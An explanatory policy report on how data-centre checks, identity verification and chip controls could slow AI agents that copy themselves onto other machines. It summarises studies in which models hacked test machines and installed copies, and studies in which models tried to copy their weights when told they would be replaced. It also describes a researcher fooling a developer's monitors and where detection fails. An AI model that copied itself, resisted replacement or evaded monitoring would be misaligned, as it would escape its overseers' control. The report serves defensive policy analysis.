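# Data-centre checks, human verification and compute controls as barriers to AI agents that copy themselves

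## What an AI agent needs in order to copy itself, and where it could be stopped

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running programs, browsing websites, sending messages and spending money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next step. Such an agent ordinarily runs on computers controlled by a person or company, who can switch it off. If it copied itself onto other machines, it could keep running after that. Three kinds of policy might prevent this by denying the copies something they need: security checks at data centres, procedures that make online users prove they are human, and controls on the chips that AI runs on.

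A *rogue agent* is an AI agent that keeps running and acting without the permission of any person or organisation responsible for it. *Autonomous replication* means an agent setting up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Either can happen without the other, since a laboratory can let an agent replicate under supervision, and a rogue agent might stay on one machine without copying itself. Neither amounts to a *loss of control scenario*, the term *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Such a scenario is a much bigger problem than, for example, a rogue agent that an administrator finds and deletes the same afternoon.

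*Training* a model produces a file of learned numbers called the *model weights*, and *inference* is running the trained model to get output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, making it an *open-weight model* that anyone may download and run. *Compute* is the computing power used for training or inference.

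In 2023, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the idea of a self-copying agent its usual form and named it "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could make money, turn money into computing power, install its own weights and software on new systems, and notice when a strategy was failing and try another. The researchers worried that risk would become very hard to bound, because it is already difficult to judge what one supervised model might do, let alone thousands or millions of copies with years of running time and some income to pay for more. They tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA. The agents finished only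 the easiest. The researchers judged them far from the threshold but warned that the tests could not rule out the next generation reaching it.

### The four requirements

To copy itself, an AI agent needs its weights, computers to run them on, money or other resources, and a way to stay in operation. RepliBench, a test suite from 2025, uses a similar breakdown.

An agent cannot copy itself without its weights. If the model is open-weight, the agent can simply download them. If the developer keeps the weights secret, somebody has to leak or steal them, because an agent that uses its model through a paid online service has no access to the file. Kinniment and colleagues left theft out of their definition of ARA so that the threshold would still be meaningful if the weights had already leaked.

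In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a US research group, instructed models to break into a prepared machine on a test network and set up a working AI model there. The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Excluding runs in which it refused, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%). The Qwen model it installed succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%) when it had to do the whole task itself, though with different surrounding software. A closed model that went rogue without stealing its own weights might therefore leave behind models much less capable than itself.

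A working copy needs more than the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as copying the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the model needs to start. An agent can also make a cheaper copy by copying only its instructions and software and paying a company for access to the model. This kind of copy doesn't need the weights or special hardware, but the company can cut off its access.

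The agent also needs computers that can run the model. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file) ran on two data-centre chips. One with 27 billion ran on a single chip and did better, producing a working copy in 16 of 48 attempts. Smaller hardware may eventually be enough. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models on cheap household devices. The agent must both take control of a machine and get a model running on it, and in Palisade's tests the break-in was easier. The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of its attempts, but went on to find the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. The break-in could easily be the harder step outside the laboratory, because each test target had a single, easy flaw planted in it and no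 defences behind that.

An agent needs money because most computers belong to somebody who charges for their use. Kinniment and colleagues mention freelance work and cybercrime as possible sources of income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses the term "resource autonomy" for the ability to acquire and spend enough funds, computing credits or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. A copy that rents its computer has to earn more than the rent before it can pay for a second copy. It also needs accounts through which to earn and pay. In 2023, METR's agents often failed to open accounts with email providers and similar services, and the researchers supplied ready-made accounts for most of the tasks so that they could test the other steps. An agent that steals its computers, however, needs little money.

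The copies then have to survive. Machines fail, owners reinstall them, companies close accounts and investigators search for the copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that treats each host machine as disposable and moves or restarts elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Euronews (2026) gave the same reason for taking Palisade's result seriously, noting that switching off one infected computer does not help if working copies exist on others. But the experiment barely tested this requirement, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. The researchers ended the longest run themselves, after the agent had passed through machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

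### Breaking out, breaking in and surviving

People have used the word "escape" for different events and have talked past each other as a result. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates these events. An agent *breaks out* when it gets beyond the test environment or other enclosure its developer put it in. It *breaks in* when it enters a computer system without the owner's permission. It *survives on its own* when it keeps running on machines its developer does not control, with a continuing supply of whatever it needs. An agent can break out and break in during a single episode and still be far from surviving on its own. If the weights never leave the developer's machines, the developer can end the episode by stopping inference.

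Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of internal tests and broken into other companies' systems. By late 2026, no publicly known agent had survived on its own. In October, Sourbut still classed "full escape" as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

Palisade's copies fit none of these descriptions well. They ran independently of any AI company, which is part of what survival requires, but on machines the researchers provided and at the researchers' instruction. Air and colleagues say they measured capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries), not propensity (whether it would try). For propensity, they cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a suitable computer cluster, and a 2024 study in which leading models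 sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies also used staged situations. A person could also launch a replicating agent on purpose, in which case the agent's propensity would hardly matter.

### Three barriers and three kinds of compute

Once copies run on other people's machines, the developer can do little about them. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that control of agents on the open internet moves away from the organisation that deployed them and towards shared infrastructure and collective action. Each of the three barriers likewise relies on somebody other than the developer, such as a data-centre operator, a website or a chip maker.

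| Barrier | What it involves | Requirement it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre security checks | Operators must check who rents their machines, what runs on them, or whether someone has broken into them | Computers; staying in operation |
| Human verification | Online services require users to show that they are people and not programs | Money and accounts, and through accounts, rented computers |
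| Compute controls | Governments restrict who gets AI chips, or chip makers build in functions that report or limit their use | Computers; staying in operation, if someone can disable the chip remotely |

A *know-your-customer (KYC) check* requires a business to establish who a customer is before serving them. Banks have long had to do this, and one kind of data-centre check would extend the requirement to companies that rent out computers. A *personhood credential* is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which person. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function in a chip, or in its built-in software, that reports or limits where, how or by whom the chip is used. *Compute governance* is the broader term for steering AI by controlling who gets chips and computing power, and for what.

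None of the barriers does much to stop an agent from getting the weights. A data-centre operator watching for intruders might notice someone copying a secret weights file, but the weights of an open-weight model are already free to download. For those models, the barriers have to block one of the other three requirements.

How well these barriers can stop an AI agent from copying itself depends on how the agent gets its compute. It can buy compute, normally by renting a machine from a cloud company. It can steal compute by breaking into a machine and using it without the owner's knowledge. Or it can run on compute that already belongs to an accomplice who knows what the agent is and lets it run.

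A KYC check applies when compute is bought, so it doesn't stop an agent from using a stolen machine, whose rightful owner may have passed the check years ago. A data-centre operator that also looks for intruders can find stolen compute in its own buildings, but not on a hijacked office server or home computer elsewhere. A human accomplice can rent machines under his real name and pass every identity check, or avoid the checks entirely by using hardware in his own house.

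Human verification has much the same gaps. It can stop a program from opening an account to rent a server or receive a payment. But an agent that breaks into a server does not need an account there, and a human accomplice can pass the check on an agent's behalf.

Controls on chips have the widest reach, at least in principle. A mechanism built into a chip stays with it whether an agent rents, steals or borrows the chip. But the mechanism would be missing from chips sold before it was introduced and from ordinary devices that can run a small model. Limits on chip supply are less targeted, because they reduce the number of chips available to legitimate users, such as hospitals, as well as to rogue agents.

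### What it means to slow the spread

Barriers with gaps like these may still be worth having if they slow the copies down, and a simple growth model shows what "slow" amounts to. Let *b* be the number of new working copies that an average copy sets up per day, and *r* the rate at which people find and remove existing copies, as a fraction of the population per day. The population then grows at the rate *b* − *r*. If *b* is larger, the number of copies doubles every 0.69 / (*b* − *r*) days, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Starting from N₀ copies with a doubling time of T days, the number after *t* days is

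N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If *r* is larger, the population shrinks, however clever the individual copies are.

In a hypothetical example, ten copies of an agent double in number every 3 days. After 30 days they have doubled ten times, giving 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 copies. If a barrier halves the growth rate, so that doubling takes 6 days, they double only five times in the same period, giving 10 × 32 = 320 copies, which is smaller by a factor of 32.

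That comparison can overstate the barrier's benefit, because the slower population also reaches 10,240, on day 60. A barrier that only lengthens the doubling time delays the copies by thirty days here. How much this helps depends on what people do in that time, for example whether they repair the flaw that the copies are using or work out how to recognise them.

In the example, if nobody is removing copies, lengthening the doubling time from 3 days to 6 requires blocking half of all new copies. A perfect check on rented machines would do that if half the copies ran on rented machines and half on stolen ones, and if the agents did not switch. But an agent that cannot rent might well switch to breaking into machines, and if it put the same effort into that, the growth rate would climb back towards its old value.

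Removing existing copies also slows growth. With a doubling time of 3 days and no removals, *b* is about 0.23 per day. Removing copies at half that rate again gives a doubling time of 6 days, even with no barrier to new copies. At a removal rate of 0.23 per day the population stays constant, and at 0.30 it halves about every ten days. A modest barrier and modest removal can therefore turn growth into decline when neither would be enough alone, which is probably the best reason to consider the three policies together.

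Real figures for *b* are scarce. Palisade's agent made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, but the researchers had prepared a vulnerable machine for each step. Outside a test, an agent would presumably spend most of its time finding the next machine to attack. Zhou and Freeman expect copies that spread across household devices to take days to double in number.

Neither rate would stay constant. Easy targets run out, which lowers *b*. The removal rate may also fall because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, copies that adapt and are better at evading detection or resisting interference outlast the others and make up a growing share of the population. A removal rate measured in the first week, when defenders are catching the copies that are easiest to detect, could be a poor estimate of the rate in the eighth week.

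## The case for security checks at data centres

In that growth model, a company that runs data centres can lower *b*, the rate at which copies set up new copies, by refusing to rent machines to a rogue agent. It can also raise *r*, the rate of removal, by finding copies on its machines and switching them off.

A government that wanted checks on the machines where a rogue AI agent would run best could get a long way by dealing with a handful of cloud companies. Larger capable models need several AI chips working together, and the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling. A firm with tens of thousands of chips in one building can run each one more cheaply than somebody with a few in an office, so many AI companies rent. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts the cloud computing market at $600 billion and describes Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet as dominating it. Renting also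 leaves the owner in control of the chips. A provider already measures each customer's use for billing and can shut off access at any stage, as GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out, whereas a seller has no such control over an ordinary chip after the sale.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who use AI compute on a large scale. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave the first full statement of the wider idea, arguing that cloud companies should secure their machines, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. They were mostly thinking of companies that train very large models, which affects how well their proposals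 apply to agents that copy themselves. But they did consider a similar case, an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, as an example of what a provider might disable.

### What an operator can find out and do

Cloud companies already collect customers' names, email addresses, card details and IP addresses, and sometimes government identity documents. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. A stricter KYC check would also establish the *beneficial owner*, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the customer, as banks do for riskier clients.

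*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how companies that export AI chips could check their buyers, and a cloud company could follow nearly the same procedure. The seller collects the buyer's registration number, its ownership structure, the names of its directors and main shareholders, and how it plans to use the chips. The seller compares these details with sanctions and export-control lists, probably using commercial software that searches corporate records for hidden links, and then signs a form stating that it has resolved every warning sign. Independent auditors can later check that the seller followed these steps. Avellar and Grunewald rate the procedure's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor could still evade it.

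Even a medium check might improve on current practice. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this became public only because Reuters journalists reviewed Chinese procurement documents.

Billing records also allow an operator to report on large users. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies send in a total for each customer twice a year, calculated as

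compute used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed actually used × running time × number of chips

The operator knows the number of chips and the running time, because it charges for them. A customer can hardly falsify either. The operator is less certain what share of their peak speed the chips reach, but it can measure this or assume a typical value.

An operator can monitor chips' physical behaviour to learn what kind of work they are doing without reading the customer's data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs as training.

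Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against deliberate disguise. Two months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had noted that nobody had done this systematically for such classifiers. They devised 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each one after training it on the others. Its accuracy averaged 92.2%, but was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises. Monitoring can also work from outside the chips, although *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has tested its power-meter method only on synthetic data.

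For now, workload monitoring works much better against secret training than against rogue agents, because a replicating agent mostly does inference. It might train now and then, for instance to adapt its copies, but a detector of training would usually have nothing to find. Recognising that a job is inference doesn't help much either, because a customer-service chatbot does inference too. The operator would need to know which model is running and for whom. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could not identify a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A more recent method, WAVE, separates families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, but Rahman and Tajdari report that its measurements make a job take at least 13 times as long.

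Security standards address theft. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2025) found that governments had mostly treated AI data centres like any others, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. She proposes a framework covering chips, networks, software, physical access and the country where the building stands. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not expert, state-backed ones. AI agents are presumably between these two groups in skill, and they are improving.

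Inspections would show whether operators follow the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators examine know-your-customer (KYC) records, usage logs and the configuration of the machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds security cameras and searches for hidden clusters. Operators can deceive inspectors. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with manufacturer labels after shipping the real ones to China. Inspectors looking for rogue agents have a different problem, because the machines are all there and they must find out what those machines are running.

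In *job accounting*, the operator keeps a list of every job on its machines and who authorised each one, and investigates any activity the list doesn't account for. One reason to do this, according to Reid and colleagues, is that copies of an agent that an organisation believes it has shut down could keep running as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees. The closest technical design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), requires a cluster's operator to prove to an outside verifier that no undeclared jobs ran on the cluster. The design does not establish whether the declared jobs are acceptable, or whether the operator has other computers elsewhere.

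In principle, job accounting works because computation leaves physical traces. Suppose an operator's scheduling software lists 900 of its 1,000 chips as busy, but readings from the individual machines show 908 drawing the power of a working chip. Eight chips are then running work that isn't on the list. This will usually be a forgotten experiment, but the operator can investigate.

The last measure requires providers to shut down a customer's account or a machine when a regulator notifies them. Cutting off an account is technically easy, and providers do it routinely. But a provider that can't tell which models its customers are running can't obey an order to stop one model everywhere, so the notice has to name an account or a machine. The duty is useful mainly because it makes shutdowns faster. If copies double every three days, their number doubles while a provider spends three days deciding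 whether to disconnect a paying customer.

### An agent tries to rent a machine

An agent with some money and a downloaded open-weight model might want to rent two Nvidia H100 chips, enough to run the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues put the price at $5–8 an hour, or roughly $3,600–5,800 for a 30-day month.

The cloud company first asks who the customer is. A proper know-your-customer (KYC) check would stop an agent that has no registered name, owner or identity document. To get past it, the agent would need a stolen identity, forged papers, a shell company or a human accomplice. Heim and colleagues were already worried in 2024 about websites that offered AI-generated pictures of fake IDs.

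If the agent gets through, it needs a means of payment in the same name. Opening a bank account would be a further obstacle, because the bank does its own KYC check. The cloud company may then ask what the machine is for and compare the answer with the customer's line of business. It would probably accept "customer-support chatbot". Avellar and Grunewald rate this cross-check as low in effectiveness, since a front company can claim a suitable business.

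Once the copy is running, the operator sees two chips doing inference, like thousands of others. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers monitoring for misuse that needs unusually large amounts of inference, but leaves open whether a cloud provider would notice even that. Two chips certainly wouldn't stand out, and the customer wouldn't appear in a report on large users.

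The next real chance to stop an agent comes when, for example, another company complains that the agent's machine is attacking it. The operator looks up the account and shuts it off. If the operator carried out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, it can also look for other accounts with the same owner or payment details, and perhaps remove a dozen copies at once. People tend to overlook this benefit of KYC. Even an agent that deceives the check has to either reuse an identity, which links its copies, or find a new one for every few copies, which slows it down. If a human accomplice rents the machines under his own name, investigators can identify and question him.

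### An agent steals a machine

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks do nothing about stolen machines, so only security and job accounting offer much protection against an agent running on them. How much they offer depends on which machine the agent is using.

If the agent takes over chips that nobody is renting, it is stealing from the operator, and job accounting should work well because the running job has no customer attached to it.

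It's harder for a data centre to detect an agent that gets into a machine a customer is already renting. The operator is usually responsible for the building, the hardware and the network, and the customer for its own software and passwords, so an agent that has found a customer's password can get in by a route the operator doesn't control. The operator's list shows the agent's job under a legitimate customer's name, and only that customer can tell the operator that it didn't start the job. A customer who pays by the hour may notice a larger bill, but one who has reserved the machine for months may not notice anything, because the bill is the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

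Operators could reduce this gap by regularly sending customers lists of what is running in their name, or by asking about sudden changes, such as a machine that used to render video and now runs inference all night. Workload monitoring would be more useful here than at sign-up, because the operator can compare the machine's current activity with its past activity. Shutting down the agent would need more care, though, because it would also disconnect the victim's machine, which might be running a hospital's booking system.

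### What METR found inside four developers

An AI developer that runs its own data centres is at once the customer, the operator and the maker of the agent. Heim and colleagues saw this as a weakness in their scheme, because no independent operator is checking and everybody involved gains from fast progress. They suggested protection for whistleblowers and direct inspection by regulators.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which is summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about their use. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment* (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), whether they would try, and whether the safeguards would stop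 them. It ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, and placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to test its monitoring by acting as a misbehaving model would.

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. At Anthropic, a rogue agent could have used enough computing to run about one copy of a frontier model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explainer from a careers-advice organisation that covers AI risk. The likely motive was to get more computing for a hard task than the agent's budget allowed. Outside artificial scenarios,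 METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The researcher, David Rein, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. He still expected Anthropic to need only days, or at most weeks, to catch a model that tried the same, because achieving anything worthwhile takes many actions. 80,000 Hours lists cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring among the places where such actions would leave traces. Even so, in two weeks one copy would become about 25 at the three-day doubling time used earlier, if nothing else held it back.

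Identity checks on customers are nearly useless against an agent inside a developer, because it works through an employee's account with the employee's permissions, and anything it starts looks like the employee's work. Job accounting suits this problem much better, particularly because some cloud jobs at Anthropic could, according to the explainer, fall outside the system for monitoring agents. A complete list of jobs, each confirmed by a person, would close that gap. Requiring two people to approve access to model weights would make it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had this rule by May 2026 and Google DeepMind planned to introduce it, but Meta was not known to have it.

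METR's more reassuring conclusion holds only if the company investigates, and it also depended on the agents being bad at evading monitoring. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that by August, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of internal tests. The assessment is therefore good evidence that an active investigation could defeat the agents of early 2026, but much weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

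### Privacy, cost, small rentals and false alarms

Businesses put confidential work on rented machines and expect the operator not to look at it. Heim and colleagues reply that most of the checks need only billing records and physical measurements. They would apply the checks only to the few customers, nearly all companies, that use enough compute to build frontier models. Privacy laws such as the EU's mostly protect individuals, so they restrict the use of data about companies less. However, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which judges that know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for cloud providers are incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy.

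The US Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and usually doesn't apply to private companies. But *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, warns that a court might treat a cloud company as an agent of the government if the company has no purpose of its own for monitoring its customers' data. Checks based on information that operators already collect for billing, maintenance or fraud prevention probably carry less of this risk than new kinds of surveillance.

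The cost is harder to judge, and Avellar and Grunewald weighed it only qualitatively. Some of the checks look cheap, since operators already keep the billing records and Rahman and Tajdari's readings don't measurably slow the work. Staff to investigate alarms and check ownership would cost more. Large companies can spread this cost over more customers than small ones can, so the rules might strengthen the firms that already dominate the market, a risk that Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

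Checking only large customers would limit both intrusion and cost, but a scheme designed for training is poorly suited to detecting replication. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. A copy that runs on two H100s for half a year uses about 365 chip-days, nearly 15,000 times less. The smaller Qwen models need only one A100 chip, which rents for $1–2 an hour.

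Heim and colleagues argue that developers would struggle to hide a large training run by splitting it to stay under a threshold. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers, and few providers have that much to offer. This is a good argument about training, where all the pieces have to work together, but it fails for replication, because each copy is a complete job and can rent from a different company. Cloud companies could share information about suspicious customers, as banks do, but that helps only if they have already identified their small customers.

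A scheme meant to stop rogue agents would therefore need know-your-customer (KYC) checks for small rentals of AI chips as well as large ones. These checks would cover students, hobbyists and start-ups, so supporters could no longer answer the privacy objection by saying that the scheme affects only a few big companies. They could still reasonably say that showing identification to rent a powerful machine is no worse than showing it to open a bank account. Even with the wider checks, the scheme would miss operators outside it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes it as very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

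False alarms are a problem because rogue agents are rare. If an operator rented out 100,000 machines and 10 of them ran a rogue agent, a rogue-agent detector as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's detector for training would find nearly all 10. This is a generous assumption, because no such detector exists. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 99,990 machines, or about 3,060. Only one alarm in roughly 310 would be real, and an operator that disconnected every flagged machine would lose customers. Heim and colleagues made a similar point about earlier classifiers with 95% accuracy, arguing that a 5% error rate may be far too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

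Combining checks can greatly reduce the number of false alarms an operator has to investigate. Suppose KYC leaves doubts about 1% of customers, and all 10 rogue agents are among them. If the operator investigates only alarms from this group, it has about 31 false ones and 10 real ones, so about one in four is real. These figures are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that KYC would cast doubt on every rogue agent, but the example illustrates why weak checks can be worth combining. Job accounting also produces false alarms, mostly because of forgotten experiments and sloppy records. These are easier to resolve because the operator can ask whether anybody recognises the job instead of judging whether it looks like the work of a rogue agent.

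## The case for controls built into AI chips and their supply

Data-centre checks work only where an operator carries them out. A control built into the chip could also work on a machine in a careless company's server room, and governments could track who has the chips.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard argument for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. They identified four useful properties of compute: it is detectable, its owners can exclude others from using it, it is easy to quantify, and very few companies produce it. They mostly had large AI developers in mind, and some of these properties are much less useful against a rogue agent.

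Large-scale AI is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. A rogue copy on two chips is far less conspicuous, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it would be "extremely difficult" to detect which computers individual copies are running on. This also weakens excludability, because an owner has to detect a rogue agent before expelling it. They point out that owners can easily expel hackers they have detected, but the main difficulty with a rogue agent is detecting it.

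Counting chips can help to limit how many copies of a rogue agent there could be, though it won't show which chips the agent is using. If agents can access 10,000 chips and each copy needs two, the population stops growing at 5,000, however short its doubling time. This ceiling holds only if the copies can't run on anything else.

AI chips suit built-in controls mainly because their supply chain is concentrated. In 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If Nvidia adds a function to its designs, most new AI chips will have it. A rule requiring such a function could also leave other electronics unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that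 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

### Registries and location checks

A *chip registry* is a list of AI chips and their owners. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier, and anyone who sells or resells it reports the transfer. Auditors then compare the list with the chips they find. The chip needs only an identifier that is hard to copy, perhaps one based on tiny physical differences between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. An international registry is still a proposal.

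Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US export-control agency pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24–48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had secretly resold 5% of its chips would have about a 95% chance of failing to produce at least one of 60 requested chips (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so removing a few more shouldn't be a great burden.

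If investigators traced an attack to a particular chip, they could use a registry to find the owner and ask them to switch the chip off. They could not tell from the registry whether a rogue agent was using a chip.

*Location verification* checks where a chip is by measuring how quickly it replies to a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

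d = c × t / 2

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rented chips, so that a customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's claim about where they are.

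Location verification is the only mechanism discussed here that is already used on a large scale. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Researchers built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia then developed its own version for its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations.

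Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that Nvidia's location checks were originally optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements in a US bill "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia representatives had privately told a congressman the company could meet them.

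A smuggler might use a fast private cable to make a distant chip seem closer to a landmark. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes measuring location over mobile networks, notes that the time limit has to allow for the slowest honest reply. Each extra millisecond allows an attacker about 100 kilometres more cable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest taking many measurements from many landmarks, which makes it harder to fake one location consistently.

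Even a perfect location check would do little against an agent that steals compute, because breaking into a chip doesn't change where the chip is. The check is more useful against human accomplices, who would find it harder to move chips to places where nobody monitors what is running.

### Licences, networking limits and off switches

An *expiring licence* is a digital permit that a chip needs to work at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system in which the licence provider issues a file that sets how much work the chip may do. The provider signs the file with its secret key and includes the chip's identity number, so nobody can forge the licence or use it on another chip. The chip checks the signature, then keeps count of its work, perhaps by counting clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. In a scheme from RAND,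 a US research organisation, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

The chip therefore needs a meter that its user can't reset and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Modern AI chips already measure many of the relevant quantities, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But a licensing system that could withstand determined attackers is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

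Licences could help against an agent on a stolen machine even before anybody suspects it is there, because the agent would use up the owner's allowance. A customer would probably notice the licence running out early, even if their bill stayed the same. If investigators had identified the chip, the provider could also refuse to renew its licence, even if the owner did not respond to them.

How quickly that would work depends on how long licences last. If licences last 30 days and investigators identify the chip at a random time, it will keep running for another 15 days on average. With the three-day doubling time used earlier, one copy would become 32 in 15 days. Two-day licences would cut the average wait to one day, but every legitimate owner would have to renew every two days.

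*Networking limits* target the large clusters used for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A manufacturer or regulator would approve a group of chips that could communicate at full speed. Each chip would slow its connections to anything outside the group, in one proposal to less than 1 gigabyte per second. No current chips have such a limit, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes the idea as speculative.

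A networking limit would barely affect a rogue copy that runs on one or two chips. O'Gara and colleagues present it as a way to restrict risky training while leaving small-scale inference alone. It is also becoming less effective against training, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

A *remote off switch* would let an authority stop a chip completely. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, designed one that spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. The circuits stop the chip unless they regularly receive signed authorisation. Ten thousand of them, with about 40,000 transistors each, would amount to only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

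This design is better suited to stopping rogue agents than a switch that needs a shutdown order, because an agent that controlled the machine might block the order but couldn't stop an authorisation from expiring. Petrie's switch is not yet a working product, and Outlook Business reported that Nvidia had said its own monitoring software was not a "kill switch".

### Flexible guarantees

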